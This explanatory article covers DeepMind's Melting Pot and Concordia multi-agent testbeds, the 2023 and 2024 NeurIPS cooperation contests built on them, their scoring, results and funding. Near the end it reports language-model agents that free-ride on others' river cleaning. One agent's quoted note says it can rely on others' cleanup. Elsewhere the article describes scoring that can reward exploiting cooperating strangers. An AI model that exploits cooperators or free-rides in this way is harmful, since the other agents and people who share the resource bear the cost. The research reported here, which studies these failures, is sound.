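# Shared testbeds and contests for cooperation among AI agents: Melting Pot and Concordia

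## What is a shared multi-agent testbed, and why did researchers want one?

Google DeepMind built Melting Pot and Concordia, two open software environments in which AI agents meet other agents whose interests partly conflict with theirs. Melting Pot's agents move in simple two-dimensional computer games, while Concordia's agents read and write descriptions of social situations in ordinary language. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a public contest based on Melting Pot in 2023 and another based on Concordia in 2024. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, backed the contests.

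In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. A testbed is a software environment in which different research groups can run and compare their agents using the same world, rules and scoring code. A contest adds a deadline, so that all the agents date from about the same time, and hidden tests, so that nobody can tune an agent to them. It also needs a ranking, which forces the organisers to combine many results into one order, and it usually offers a prize, which attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

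Most agents in Melting Pot come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the agent's action, the fallen coins are its observation and the dollar is its reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and an agent that learns from its winnings will gradually shift to guessing "two" without being told about the bias.

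Unlike coins in a game, other agents respond to the player. When several agents learn in the same world, each one's behaviour is part of the environment the others face, so a policy that worked with earlier partners may fail with later ones. This causes much of the difficulty of multi-agent research.

The agents entered in Concordia run on language models, which have already learned from a vast body of text how to continue a passage. The code around the model, called a scaffold, gives it a description of the situation and selected memories, prompts it for what the character would do next, and passes the answer back to the simulated world. An entrant can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting the scaffold, without any further training.

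### Mixed motives in numbers

Both contests concern mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so cooperation can benefit them but is hard to achieve. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the conventional pay-offs, shown below with player A's first.

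| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who each reason correctly end with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the general conditions. T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R is the reward for joint cooperation (3), P is the punishment for joint defection (1) and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

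When the game is repeated for 200 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each, and two who always defect earn 200 each. The strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a constant defector, it loses the first round and then both defect, so it earns 199 points to the defector's 204. Against a copy of itself, it earns 600. It never outscores its opponent, but it can still do very well in a field where enough others are willing to cooperate.

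With more players, the trap gets harder to escape. Suppose seven people live off a berry patch that grows only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Each turn of cleaning adds seven berries, which all seven people share equally, but the cleaner loses picking time worth three berries. Cleaning therefore brings the cleaner one berry and loses them three. If everybody cleans, each person nets four berries; if nobody does, each nets nothing; if six clean and one keeps picking, the shirker gets six and the cleaners net three each. In general, if each contribution produces a benefit b, split equally among N people, and the contributor loses c, the trap exists whenever b/N < c < b. A situation like this, where doing what is best for each individual leaves the group worse off, is called a social dilemma.

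Tit for tat doesn't help much here, because a player who stops cleaning to punish the shirker also punishes the five others who did their share. People in real commons get around this with rules, reputations and fines aimed at the offender, and an artificial agent would need something similar. The berry patch is a simplified version of Clean Up, one of the games described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). In the full game, the agents have to find the river, work out that dirty water stops the berries from growing, and notice what the others are doing, rather than choose "clean" or "shirk" from a menu.

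The organisers of the 2023 contest wanted to define what makes an agent good at such situations before they wrote a scoring rule. Their report on the results, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), informally defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They adapted this from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", adding the partners and the condition about welfare.

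The use of partners also has a precedent. Trivedi and colleagues cite Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, for the view that a realistic measure must give more weight to environments that contain other socially able agents. The organisers included the condition about welfare because many social skills can be used to coerce as well as to cooperate. For example, an agent that can make a believable promise to keep the peace can probably also make a believable threat. The organisers wanted to encourage the skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion.

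The researchers measured social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns, which they said was for simplicity. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the sum is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. In the berry patch, it is 28 when all seven clean and 24 when one shirks, so a single free rider lowers the total by only a seventh. The sum doesn't reflect how returns are divided, so a different measure of welfare could rank the same behaviour differently.

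Drawing on Legg and Hutter also brought a practical problem, because nobody can compute their formal measure. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. A contest needs a list short enough to run, so the organisers have to decide which situations count as the "wide range".

### Earlier tournaments

By then, people had been running contests between social strategies for four decades. The political scientist Robert Axelrod started the tradition because existing research gave little help to someone playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports his first tournament. He recruited mainly experts in game theory, who submitted 14 programs that chose whether to cooperate or defect based on the history of play. He ran each program against every other,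 a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points. It also won a second tournament, which had 63 programs and matches of unannounced length.

The result became famous, but the programs' task was simple. Each program chose between two moves with one partner at a time, and its designer knew the rules and pay-offs in advance. The tournament did not test whether a program could work out what game it was in, talk to its partner or manage a group.

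Thirty years later, biologists held a tournament to find out when copying others works better than learning things for oneself. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports that it offered a first prize of €10,000 and drew 104 entries. Each entry was a rule for when simulated creatures should try something new, watch others or use what they already knew. There were 100 possible behaviours, whose pay-offs changed over time. Creatures with higher average pay-offs had more offspring, and an entry's score was the share of the population that ended up following it.

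The winning rule relied almost wholly on copying. This worked because the creatures tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw a selection of good ideas. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) reports that copying mistakes were an important source of new behaviour, and that when the organisers switched the mistakes off, populations that relied more on copying did worse on average. That looks rather like a commons problem, in which everyone would like somebody else to make the discoveries. But the creatures could neither recognise nor address one another, which ruled out reciprocity, reputation and promises.

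The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a series of bargaining contests, began in 2010 with seven teams and had 24 by 2015 (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*). Entrants submitted programs that exchanged offers over several issues at once without knowing the other side's preferences or strategy. In an early attempt to score welfare as well as success, the organisers gave separate prizes for the deals that were best for the agent and for the deals that were best for both sides together. They found that no strategy did best in every negotiation and that very accommodating agents got exploited. The agents could make offers but could not argue for them, and as of 2015 the organisers still listed argument and human-like negotiation as unsolved challenges.

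The closest forerunner of Melting Pot was MARLÖ, a 2018 contest for learning agents in the video game Minecraft. *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes its three games. In one, agents could corner an animal together for 1 point each or walk out of the pen alone for a safe 0.2. In the other two, teams raced to build a structure or carry off treasure. Entrants could train on endless variants of each game, but the organisers kept the final variants secret and ranked the agents through a play-off. Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge* reports 133 participants. The winning team, from Bielefeld University, had its agent imitate recorded actions of human players. Katja Hofmann, who led the project at Microsoft, said that generalisation across tasks and partners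 was "nowhere near solved".

MARLÖ had hidden tests, learning agents and more than one game. But its conflicts were mostly between teams, so researchers could learn little from it about how an agent treats a neighbour who is neither teammate nor enemy. Its opponents were whoever else had entered that year, so someone who built a better agent in 2020 had no fixed set of unfamiliar agents to test it against.

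### The missing test set

Leibo and colleagues, who built Melting Pot, opened their 2021 paper by complaining that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no broadly accepted test set. They wrote that this had held the field back because researchers could not easily get "like-for-like comparisons between algorithms". They contrasted the field with image recognition, where ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, gave everyone the same task, with some pictures held back from training. A program that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on the rest. Multi-agent researchers often did the equivalent of testing on the training pictures by training a group of agents together and then reporting how well those same agents got on.

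The older literature on the prisoner's dilemma had a similar weakness. Knight and colleagues complain that researchers proposed hundreds of strategies over fifty years, but often described them incompletely and tested them against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents.

One reason nobody had fixed this for learning agents was the effort of making new tests. Labelling another picture takes little work, but Leibo and colleagues compare building another test world to designing a new computer game. They instead made new tests by changing the inhabitants of an existing world. They and others then turned the result into a contest. The abstract on NeurIPS's *Melting Pot Contest* page lists four advances on earlier efforts: mixed motives, unfamiliar partners, several environments, and games with more than seven players.

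The wish for like-for-like results is a wish for comparability, which here means the degree to which a difference in score can be put down to the entries themselves and read on one scale. Axelrod's tournaments show how easily it slips away, since later researchers have been able to rerun them. Chance is one leak. Knight and colleagues replayed the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code, and tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won most of the others. The choice of opponents is another. With a 1% chance that any move comes out wrong, Borufsen's program finished above tit for tat, and when the researchers added 209 strategies from a modern library, it was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. (The comparison with errors is a little unfair, as they admit, because authors who had expected errors would have written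 different programs.)

Tit for tat's standing as the best strategy in 1980 also depended partly on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the first tournament's 15 programs, including the random one, by matches won instead of points collected. Tit for tat, which cannot win a match, came last. They also tried every way of splitting the field into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%. These results don't make tit for tat a bad rule.

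Social realism is how closely a testbed's people, preferences, relationships, institutions and stakes match those of the society it is meant to inform us about. A perfectly repeatable test can have almost none of it. The organisers of the copying tournament deliberately made their creatures anonymous and mute because they valued a simple, accessible and general design over further complexity. The negotiation organisers instead added features every year to make the bargaining more realistic, including offers that lost value with delay in 2011, the option of a deal elsewhere in 2012 and a third negotiator by 2015. These changes also meant that the winners of 2011 and 2015 had been tested on different tasks.

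## How does Melting Pot test agents among strangers?

Melting Pot keeps a test's world fixed and changes the other agents in it. Leibo and colleagues describe this design as "substrate + background population = scenario". The substrate is the world's map, objects and rules. The background population is made up of agents that the designers trained in advance and that the agents being tested have never met. Researchers may use scenarios for testing but not for training.

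### Train, freeze, test

One example is Clean Up, a seven-player game about a polluted river. A researcher has unlimited access to the substrate and can train agents on it by any method. Each agent sees an 88-by-88-pixel image showing nine squares in front of it, one behind and five to either side. It can move, turn, clean water, or fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps, and it earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate, and apples stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. The cleaning beam has a short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river.

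The researcher then freezes the agents, so they get no further training. A frozen agent can still react to what has happened since the episode began, because its policy takes its earlier observations and actions as input. If it sees others at the river, it can go and pick apples. But it must have learned to do that during training, because the test is zero-shot, meaning the agent first meets the strangers when scoring starts.

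Next, the software fills the places in the game with bots from the background population and focal agents from the population the researcher trained, drawing each one independently. Suppose that one of seven trained agents always cleans and the other six always pick apples. They do well in training, where all seven are present. But in a scenario with four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (6/7)⁴, or about 54%. Leibo and colleagues chose independent draws to penalise teams that depend on a fixed division of labour. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to decide who does what during the episode.

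### Minority, majority, everybody

Leibo and colleagues explain their choice of tests with the example of a company that releases a fleet of self-driving cars, each of which makes its own decisions. The company may not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or make up most of the traffic. The proportion could change overnight, for example if a competitor recalled its cars. DeepMind's announcement of the suite, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), adds that traffic is a social dilemma because each car has a reason to hurry its passenger along, and the resulting congestion slows everybody down.

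Visitor-mode scenarios correspond to the small fleet, since bots outnumber the focal agents. In Allelopathic Harvest, for instance, sixteen players plant berries in three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers. In one scenario, four visitors who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. If the visitors keep planting red, they only make everyone worse off, so they do best to plant green too.

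Resident-mode scenarios correspond to the popular fleet, with more focal agents than bots, though some scenarios have equal numbers of each. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents have to keep the apples growing without help from three bots that only eat. Trivedi and colleagues note that a policy that works for a few agents often fails when many use it, which is a practical reason to test both modes. For example, one agent that takes too much from a common resource may do little harm, but many such agents can destroy it.

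In the most extreme test, universalisation, the software draws one focal agent and puts copies of it in every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that. The test involves no strangers, so a researcher could train on it directly, and Leibo and colleagues included it to diagnose failures rather than to measure generalisation. Some groups scored far lower on it than in training. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules around to keep two food-producing reactions going, one group of agents earned an average of 237.9 in training, and 1.5 when copies of a single agent filled the game.

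### The formula

The score for a scenario is the focal per-capita return, the average reward earned by the focal agents:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ(π | M)], where i runs from 1 to N

- M is the substrate and N is the number of players in it.
- f is the focal population and g is the background population. Each is a probability distribution over agents, from which the software draws players.
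- c is a list of N ones and zeros that records who sits where. cᵢ is 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a bot, and m is the number of ones.
- π is the line-up for an episode. Player i comes from f if cᵢ is 1 and from g if cᵢ is 0.
- Rᵢ(π | M) is the total reward that player i can expect in an episode with that line-up, and E averages over the possible line-ups.

If three focal agents visit four bots in Clean Up and collect 120, 90 and 60 apples, then c contains three ones, m is 3 and the episode's score is 90. The bots' apples don't count toward the score.

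### Making the strangers

The designers also used reinforcement learning to make the bots. They first decide what behaviour they want, then choose rewards that should produce it. These don't have to be the game's own rewards, because the software can reward a bot for any event in the game. In Capture the Flag, for example, bots got a reward of 1 for zapping an opponent, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. Such rewards make a bot's task much easier than that of a focal agent, which has to learn from pixels and the final reward.

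Some behaviour depends too much on circumstances to be trained with a single reward. For Clean Up, the designers wanted a bot that cleans only when other players do. They trained a network to pursue several simple goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. During play, a short Python script set the goal to cleaning if others were cleaning and to eating if they weren't. The designers call this kind of bot a puppet.

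Small changes to the script make quite different tests. One version of the bot cleans when at least one other player is cleaning, while a more suspicious version waits for two. Suppose one suspicious bot joins six focal agents and becomes the third cleaner. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number, so one of the focal agents might return to the orchard. The bot would then see only one other cleaner and leave too, and one agent can't keep the river clean enough. The focal agents do best to accept three cleaners.

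The bots also have to cope with focal agents that don't exist yet, so the designers trained some of them alongside "free" bots that pursued the game's real reward and would probably behave more like future focal agents. They then tested each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected it if it didn't behave as trained.

The designers also wanted to test a kind of trust that they didn't know how to train. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players have to guard one each and avoid overharvesting the apples they share. The designers penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, which made it guard one entrance and eat only the apples there. To a focal agent, the bots look like trustworthy partners, although they have no general grasp of trust.

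The designers trained most of the 2021 bots with two of the algorithms that they then tested, so the bots were less like strangers than they might have been. Leibo and colleagues expected the background populations to improve as researchers turned better agents into new bots.

### An encounter in numbers

In several substrates with "in the matrix" in their names, players walk around collecting tokens that stand for the moves of a classic game, and a player starts an encounter by hitting another with a beam. In the prisoner's dilemma version, eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. The pay-offs are conventional, except that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5.

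Players rarely carry only one kind of token, so the software turns each inventory into a mixed strategy, meaning a set of weights on the possible moves. The weight on a move is that token's share of the inventory. Say A has three cooperate tokens and one defect token, which makes A 75% cooperative. B has one cooperate token and four defect tokens, which makes B 20% cooperative. Multiplying the weights gives the following:

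| A's move | B's move | Weight | A's pay-off | B's pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

A gets 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.85, and B gets 0.15 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.05. If A had collected only defect tokens, A would have received 1.6 and B 0.8.

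The player with the smaller reward, here A, also leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps and returns with an empty inventory, while the winner keeps playing with the same tokens. Exploitation therefore hurts the victim more than the pay-offs alone would. Players can't see each other's inventories, but A could have avoided the loss by watching what B picked up. Each player has its own colour in this game, so A could also have remembered how B behaved earlier.

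### The 2021 experiments

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used it to compare three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one that had done very well in single-agent tests; and OPRE, which was built for games with several agents. For each algorithm and substrate, they trained a group of agents, one for each place in the game, for a billion steps each. They also trained "prosocial" variants, whose agents shared rewards during training so that each learned to raise the group's average reward instead of its own.

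Rewards differ a lot between games, so the researchers rescaled them so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was often an agent that moved at random, and the best was often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE and A3C, but each algorithm was trained only once per substrate, so this ranking isn't very reliable. None of the algorithms learned to cook in the two Collaborative Cooking substrates.

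Overall, the reward-sharing agents scored worse than the selfish ones. The raw rewards for V-MPO show where the trouble arose.

| Substrate and company | Selfish agents | Reward-sharing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: among themselves | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: six with two defecting bots | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: one with seven cooperating bots | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Commons Harvest: among themselves | 16.3 | 65.7 |
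| Commons Harvest: fourteen with two greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest: ten with six greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up: among themselves | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up: four with three free-riding bots | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean Up: three with four altruistic bots | 280.5 | 354.5 |

When they played only with each other, the reward-sharing agents did far better in all three games. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors cut their reward by two-thirds. During training, no agent could gain by defecting, because all of them received the same share of the total reward. They therefore learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, and got no practice in avoiding or resisting defectors.

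The open version of Commons Harvest, in which anyone can reach any apple, shows the same fragility. Apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer others nearby, and they don't grow back at all once a patch is empty. The selfish agents' reward hardly changed when greedy bots joined them, probably because the agents were already ruining the patches themselves. Agents that moved at random earned 30.0 when they played only with each other, nearly twice as much as the selfish agents earned after a billion steps of training.

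Sharing rewards can also make learning harder. In a group of seven, an agent gets a seventh of everything that anyone earns, even while it stands still, so it is hard to tell which of its actions helped. Some agents learn to do very little, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

Sharing rewards worked in Clean Up because it gave agents a reason to clean. In the simplified berry patch, a selfish cleaner gives up three berries to get one back. If the group pools its rewards, each turn of cleaning raises the total by four berries, and the cleaner gains four-sevenths of a berry. In general, sharing removes the trap whenever the group gains more from an action than the agent gives up to take it. In Clean Up itself, selfish agents ended up with no apples under all three algorithms, and only the reward-sharing agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues concluded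 that a good agent would have to be selfish or prosocial depending on the circumstances.

### Whose reward should count?

In the prisoner's dilemma row with seven cooperating bots, the bots would have cooperated with the visitor, and the reward-sharing agent scored low largely because it didn't take advantage of them. The designers describe defection in their notes as the rational choice for that visitor. For the scenario in which two cooperating bots visit six focal agents, the designers recommend cooperating with familiar players and defecting against the newcomers. A high focal return can therefore mean that an agent is good at exploiting strangers.

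Leibo and colleagues were aware that a score could miss harm to others, and proposed two secondary measures. The background per-capita return is the average reward of the bots. It could reveal side effects on the wider population and give a hint of how the agents might affect people. The second measure is the equality of the bots' rewards:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ)

Here n is the number of bots, rᵢ is the reward of bot i (with negative rewards counted as zero), and the double sum adds up the differences between all pairs. If four bots earn 20 each, Q is 1. If three earn 10 and one earns 30, it is 0.75. If one bot takes everything, it is 0.25. (The researchers give the minimum as 0, but with n bots the formula can't go below 1/n.)

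On the first of these measures, bots earned more on average alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the reward-sharing agents had failed to learn their part. The reward-sharing agents usually didn't reduce equality either, except in Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly. There the bots earned much more in total but a little less equally, probably because not every bot could find a cooperative agent to exploit.

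So the choice of measure largely decides which kind of agent looks better. Leibo and colleagues made focal return primary because they wanted a rigorous, easily interpreted number for comparing algorithms. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) add that the total reward of all players wouldn't work across the whole suite, because it is always zero in purely competitive games. That is a good reason not to use the total in Capture the Flag, but a weaker one for mixed-motive games like the four in the 2023 contest. The contest's organisers also ranked entries by focal return.

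### Melting Pot 2.0

The second version, released in 2022, has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also fully supports roles, which let players in the same game differ in what they see, do or want. In the new Allelopathic Harvest, for example, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green by default, whereas all sixteen preferred red in the first version. Some of the added games involve less familiar social problems. In Gift Refinements, a token becomes more valuable when a player gives it away, so players gain if they can trust others to give something back.

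The designers replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios with new versions, according to the software's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. Scores from 2021 therefore can't be compared with scores from 2022.

The algorithms' ranking also changed. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each substrate instead of once. A3C, now renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Their main explanation is PopArt, a component that adjusts for differences in the size of rewards. V-MPO had it in 2021 and A3C didn't, so the first ranking may have partly compared agents with and without PopArt. The shared test set made the discrepancy easy to notice, but its scores weren't enough to identify which part of an agent was responsible.

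The results for reward sharing were more stable. With new bots and more training runs, the reward-sharing agents again did worse overall and were again the only ones to learn Clean Up. They also did best in several other games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Commons Harvest.

Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge problems with the rescaled scores. In several scenarios the exploiter did no better than a random agent, so it didn't provide a sensible upper limit. In one cooking scenario the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. In Coins, players can take each other's coins at the owner's expense. The random agent had a large negative reward there, which gave the other agents high rescaled scores even though none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate. For instance, if the random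 agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 2, an agent that gets 0 has a rescaled score of 0.98.

### Use and upkeep since 2022

In its 2021 announcement, DeepMind said it planned to maintain and extend the suite. It later added a game called Hidden Agenda and, in June 2024, the scenarios from the 2023 contest. A subsequent release fixed two of these scenarios, a Clean Up scenario that used the wrong bot and a Territory scenario that was an exact copy of another. Google DeepMind still promises maintenance in its current description of the package, *Melting Pot*, but no longer lists universalisation among the things the suite tests. Recent upkeep has been light. In the latest year covered by Ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot*, a page of statistics about the project, automated tools submitted 46 of the 48 proposed code changes.

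The need for computing power has limited who can train agents on the suite. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), who include Leibo, say in *SocialJax* that training on Melting Pot takes more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time, and that DeepMind never published the code for its baseline algorithms. They rebuilt several of the games to run on graphics chips, and their version trains agents at least 50 times faster on a machine with one such chip. They also measure specific actions, such as how much of the river the agents clean, because they think rewards alone can't fully capture how agents behave.

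Language models offer a way to avoid the training. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a language-model agent on 30 Melting Pot scenarios. The agent writes down guesses about another player's strategy, predicts that player's next move from each guess, and raises or lowers its confidence in the guess depending on whether the prediction was right. Once a guess has proved reliable, the agent plans around it. It did better than the trained algorithms in three of the four environments, although some of those algorithms had trained for a billion steps. The test conditions weren't quite the same, because the agent read a text description of the map instead of pixels and left the details of movement to a hand-written program.

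Researchers still use the official bots as strangers. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), three bots serve as unfamiliar partners in a two-player mining game. Other papers use the substrates for other purposes. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses Clean Up to study fairness, and *ActionParty* (2026) redraws the game maps to train a model that generates playable video. Some papers also change the settings. Episodes of Clean Up last 150 steps in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), compared with 1,000 in the original suite, so rewards from the two can't be compared.

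Some current language models still have the problem that earlier agents had in Clean Up. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports on models that played repeated trials of a related game. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning well. Four others, including GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. After a successful trial, one agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The researchers suggest that agents may overlook the value of cleaning because they see only their own apple rewards.

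## Who ran and paid for the contests, and who entered?

Largely the same people ran both contests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* lists nine organisers. Four worked at Google DeepMind and two at MIT. The other three, Jesse Clifton, Lewis Hammond and Akbir Khan, had roles both at the foundation and elsewhere, according to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. The foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* lists fourteen organisers, seven of them from Google DeepMind. Eight of the fourteen had also organised the 2023 contest. The ninth organiser from 2023, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, became an adviser, as did Tim Baarslag, who had earlier co-written the history of the negotiation contests.

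The two sponsors, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, have close ties. Two of the foundation's five current trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, are researchers at Google DeepMind. Graepel, who joined the board in October 2025, co-authored the first Melting Pot paper. Joel Leibo, the first author of that paper and an organiser of both contests, is an adviser to the foundation.

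One circle of people built the testbeds, chose the tests, set the scoring rules and led the writing of the official reports. None of this is improper, and a young field has few specialists to choose from. The reports' reviewers provided outside checks, and anyone willing to rerun the code still can. The organisers of the second contest made that easier by publishing the scenarios and the entrants' agents, and by naming the exact version of Concordia they had used (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

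### What the foundation wanted

Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit formerly called the Center on Emerging Risk Research, backs the foundation with a $15 million commitment. Its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists its interests as conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 and was an early investor in Anthropic. Clifton now works there as a grantmaker and is a trustee of the foundation.

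Contests were a small part of the foundation's work. It lists grants, workshops and seminars as separate activities, but puts prizes and tournaments under "other" activities, as a way to improve understanding of cooperative intelligence. It says its grants can fund new test environments and measures of cooperation, and it funded the Melting Pot contest through a grant.

The foundation wants what it calls differential progress, meaning research that improves cooperation more than it improves skills that also serve deception or coercion. Trivedi and colleagues gave the same aim for the 2023 contest, "to the extent that this is possible". To pursue it, they used only scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. That is a fairly weak safeguard, because an agent might score better by cooperating better or by being better at the game in general, and the contest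 had no separate test of general ability to distinguish the two.

The Cooperative AI Foundation described a different priority for 2024 in *Concordia Contest*, its March 2025 look back. The "primary goal" was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models, and finding out which designs led to more cooperation was secondary.

It's hard to tell how much the aim had changed, because the foundation's announcements before the two contests are very similar. In both, it promised to drive progress in cooperative AI, build agreement on how to measure cooperation, and engage more researchers. The emphasis on community may partly reflect what the organisers felt they had achieved by the end. But Norman and Hammond had already argued in the foundation's 2024 strategy that universities, AI companies and governments paid too little attention to the subject, and a contest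 is a fairly cheap way to get attention.

A contest's aim affects how one should judge its results. Measuring progress requires a sound ranking, but a contest meant to build a community can succeed with an unreliable one, as long as people enter and keep working on the problem afterwards.

### The money

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave MIT $134,175 for the 2023 contest, according to its list of grants, which names Hadfield-Menell as the recipient. The contest used the existing Melting Pot suite and new material made for the occasion.

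Each contest had a modest prize pool of $10,000. In 2023 the organisers split it into $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 for the top three teams. Each contest also offered $10,000 in travel grants and up to $50,000 in computing credits, so the support for participants was worth up to six times as much as the prizes.

In 2023 only applicants from listed countries could get computing credits, and in 2024 the organisers reserved them for under-resourced and underrepresented groups. In both years, entrants had to apply within about three weeks of the start. The foundation reports that contestants received $33,000 in computing support in 2024 through Google DeepMind's sponsorship, about two-thirds of what the organisers had offered. For 2023, Trivedi and colleagues give only the upper limit on this support.

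These figures probably leave out the largest cost, the time of the people who wrote the scenarios, fixed the software and ran the evaluations. Seven Google DeepMind employees helped organise the second contest, and even a few weeks' work from each would have cost far more than the prizes.

Academic credit was another reward. In both years, the organisers invited top performers to co-author a report for the NeurIPS track on datasets and benchmarks, and a doctoral student may well value a NeurIPS paper more than third prize. Nine entrants became authors of the 2023 report, and the 2024 report credits almost 70 for notable contributions.

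The organisers also recruited people before the 2024 contest opened. The foundation and Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety hackathons, ran a weekend event on 6–8 September, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. The event offered $2,000 in prizes and a chance to practise building Concordia agents. Some of the teams that later entered the contest first met there.

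### From sign-up to final

| | 2023 (Melting Pot) | 2024 (Concordia) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions open | 31 August to 18 November | 15 September to 15 November |
| Submissions allowed | Two a day | One a day |
| Participants | Over 600 | 197 |
| Submissions | 672 | 878 attempts |
| Teams, by the foundation's count | 117 | – |
| Teams in the development phase | 73 | – |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |

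The 2023 counts don't quite agree. The foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. Trivedi and colleagues mention more than 100 teams in their summary, but say that only 73 submitted agents in the development phase, when entrants could test their agents on 22 public scenarios. Neither source explains what happened to the other 44 teams, which may have registered without submitting anything or submitted agents that failed to run.

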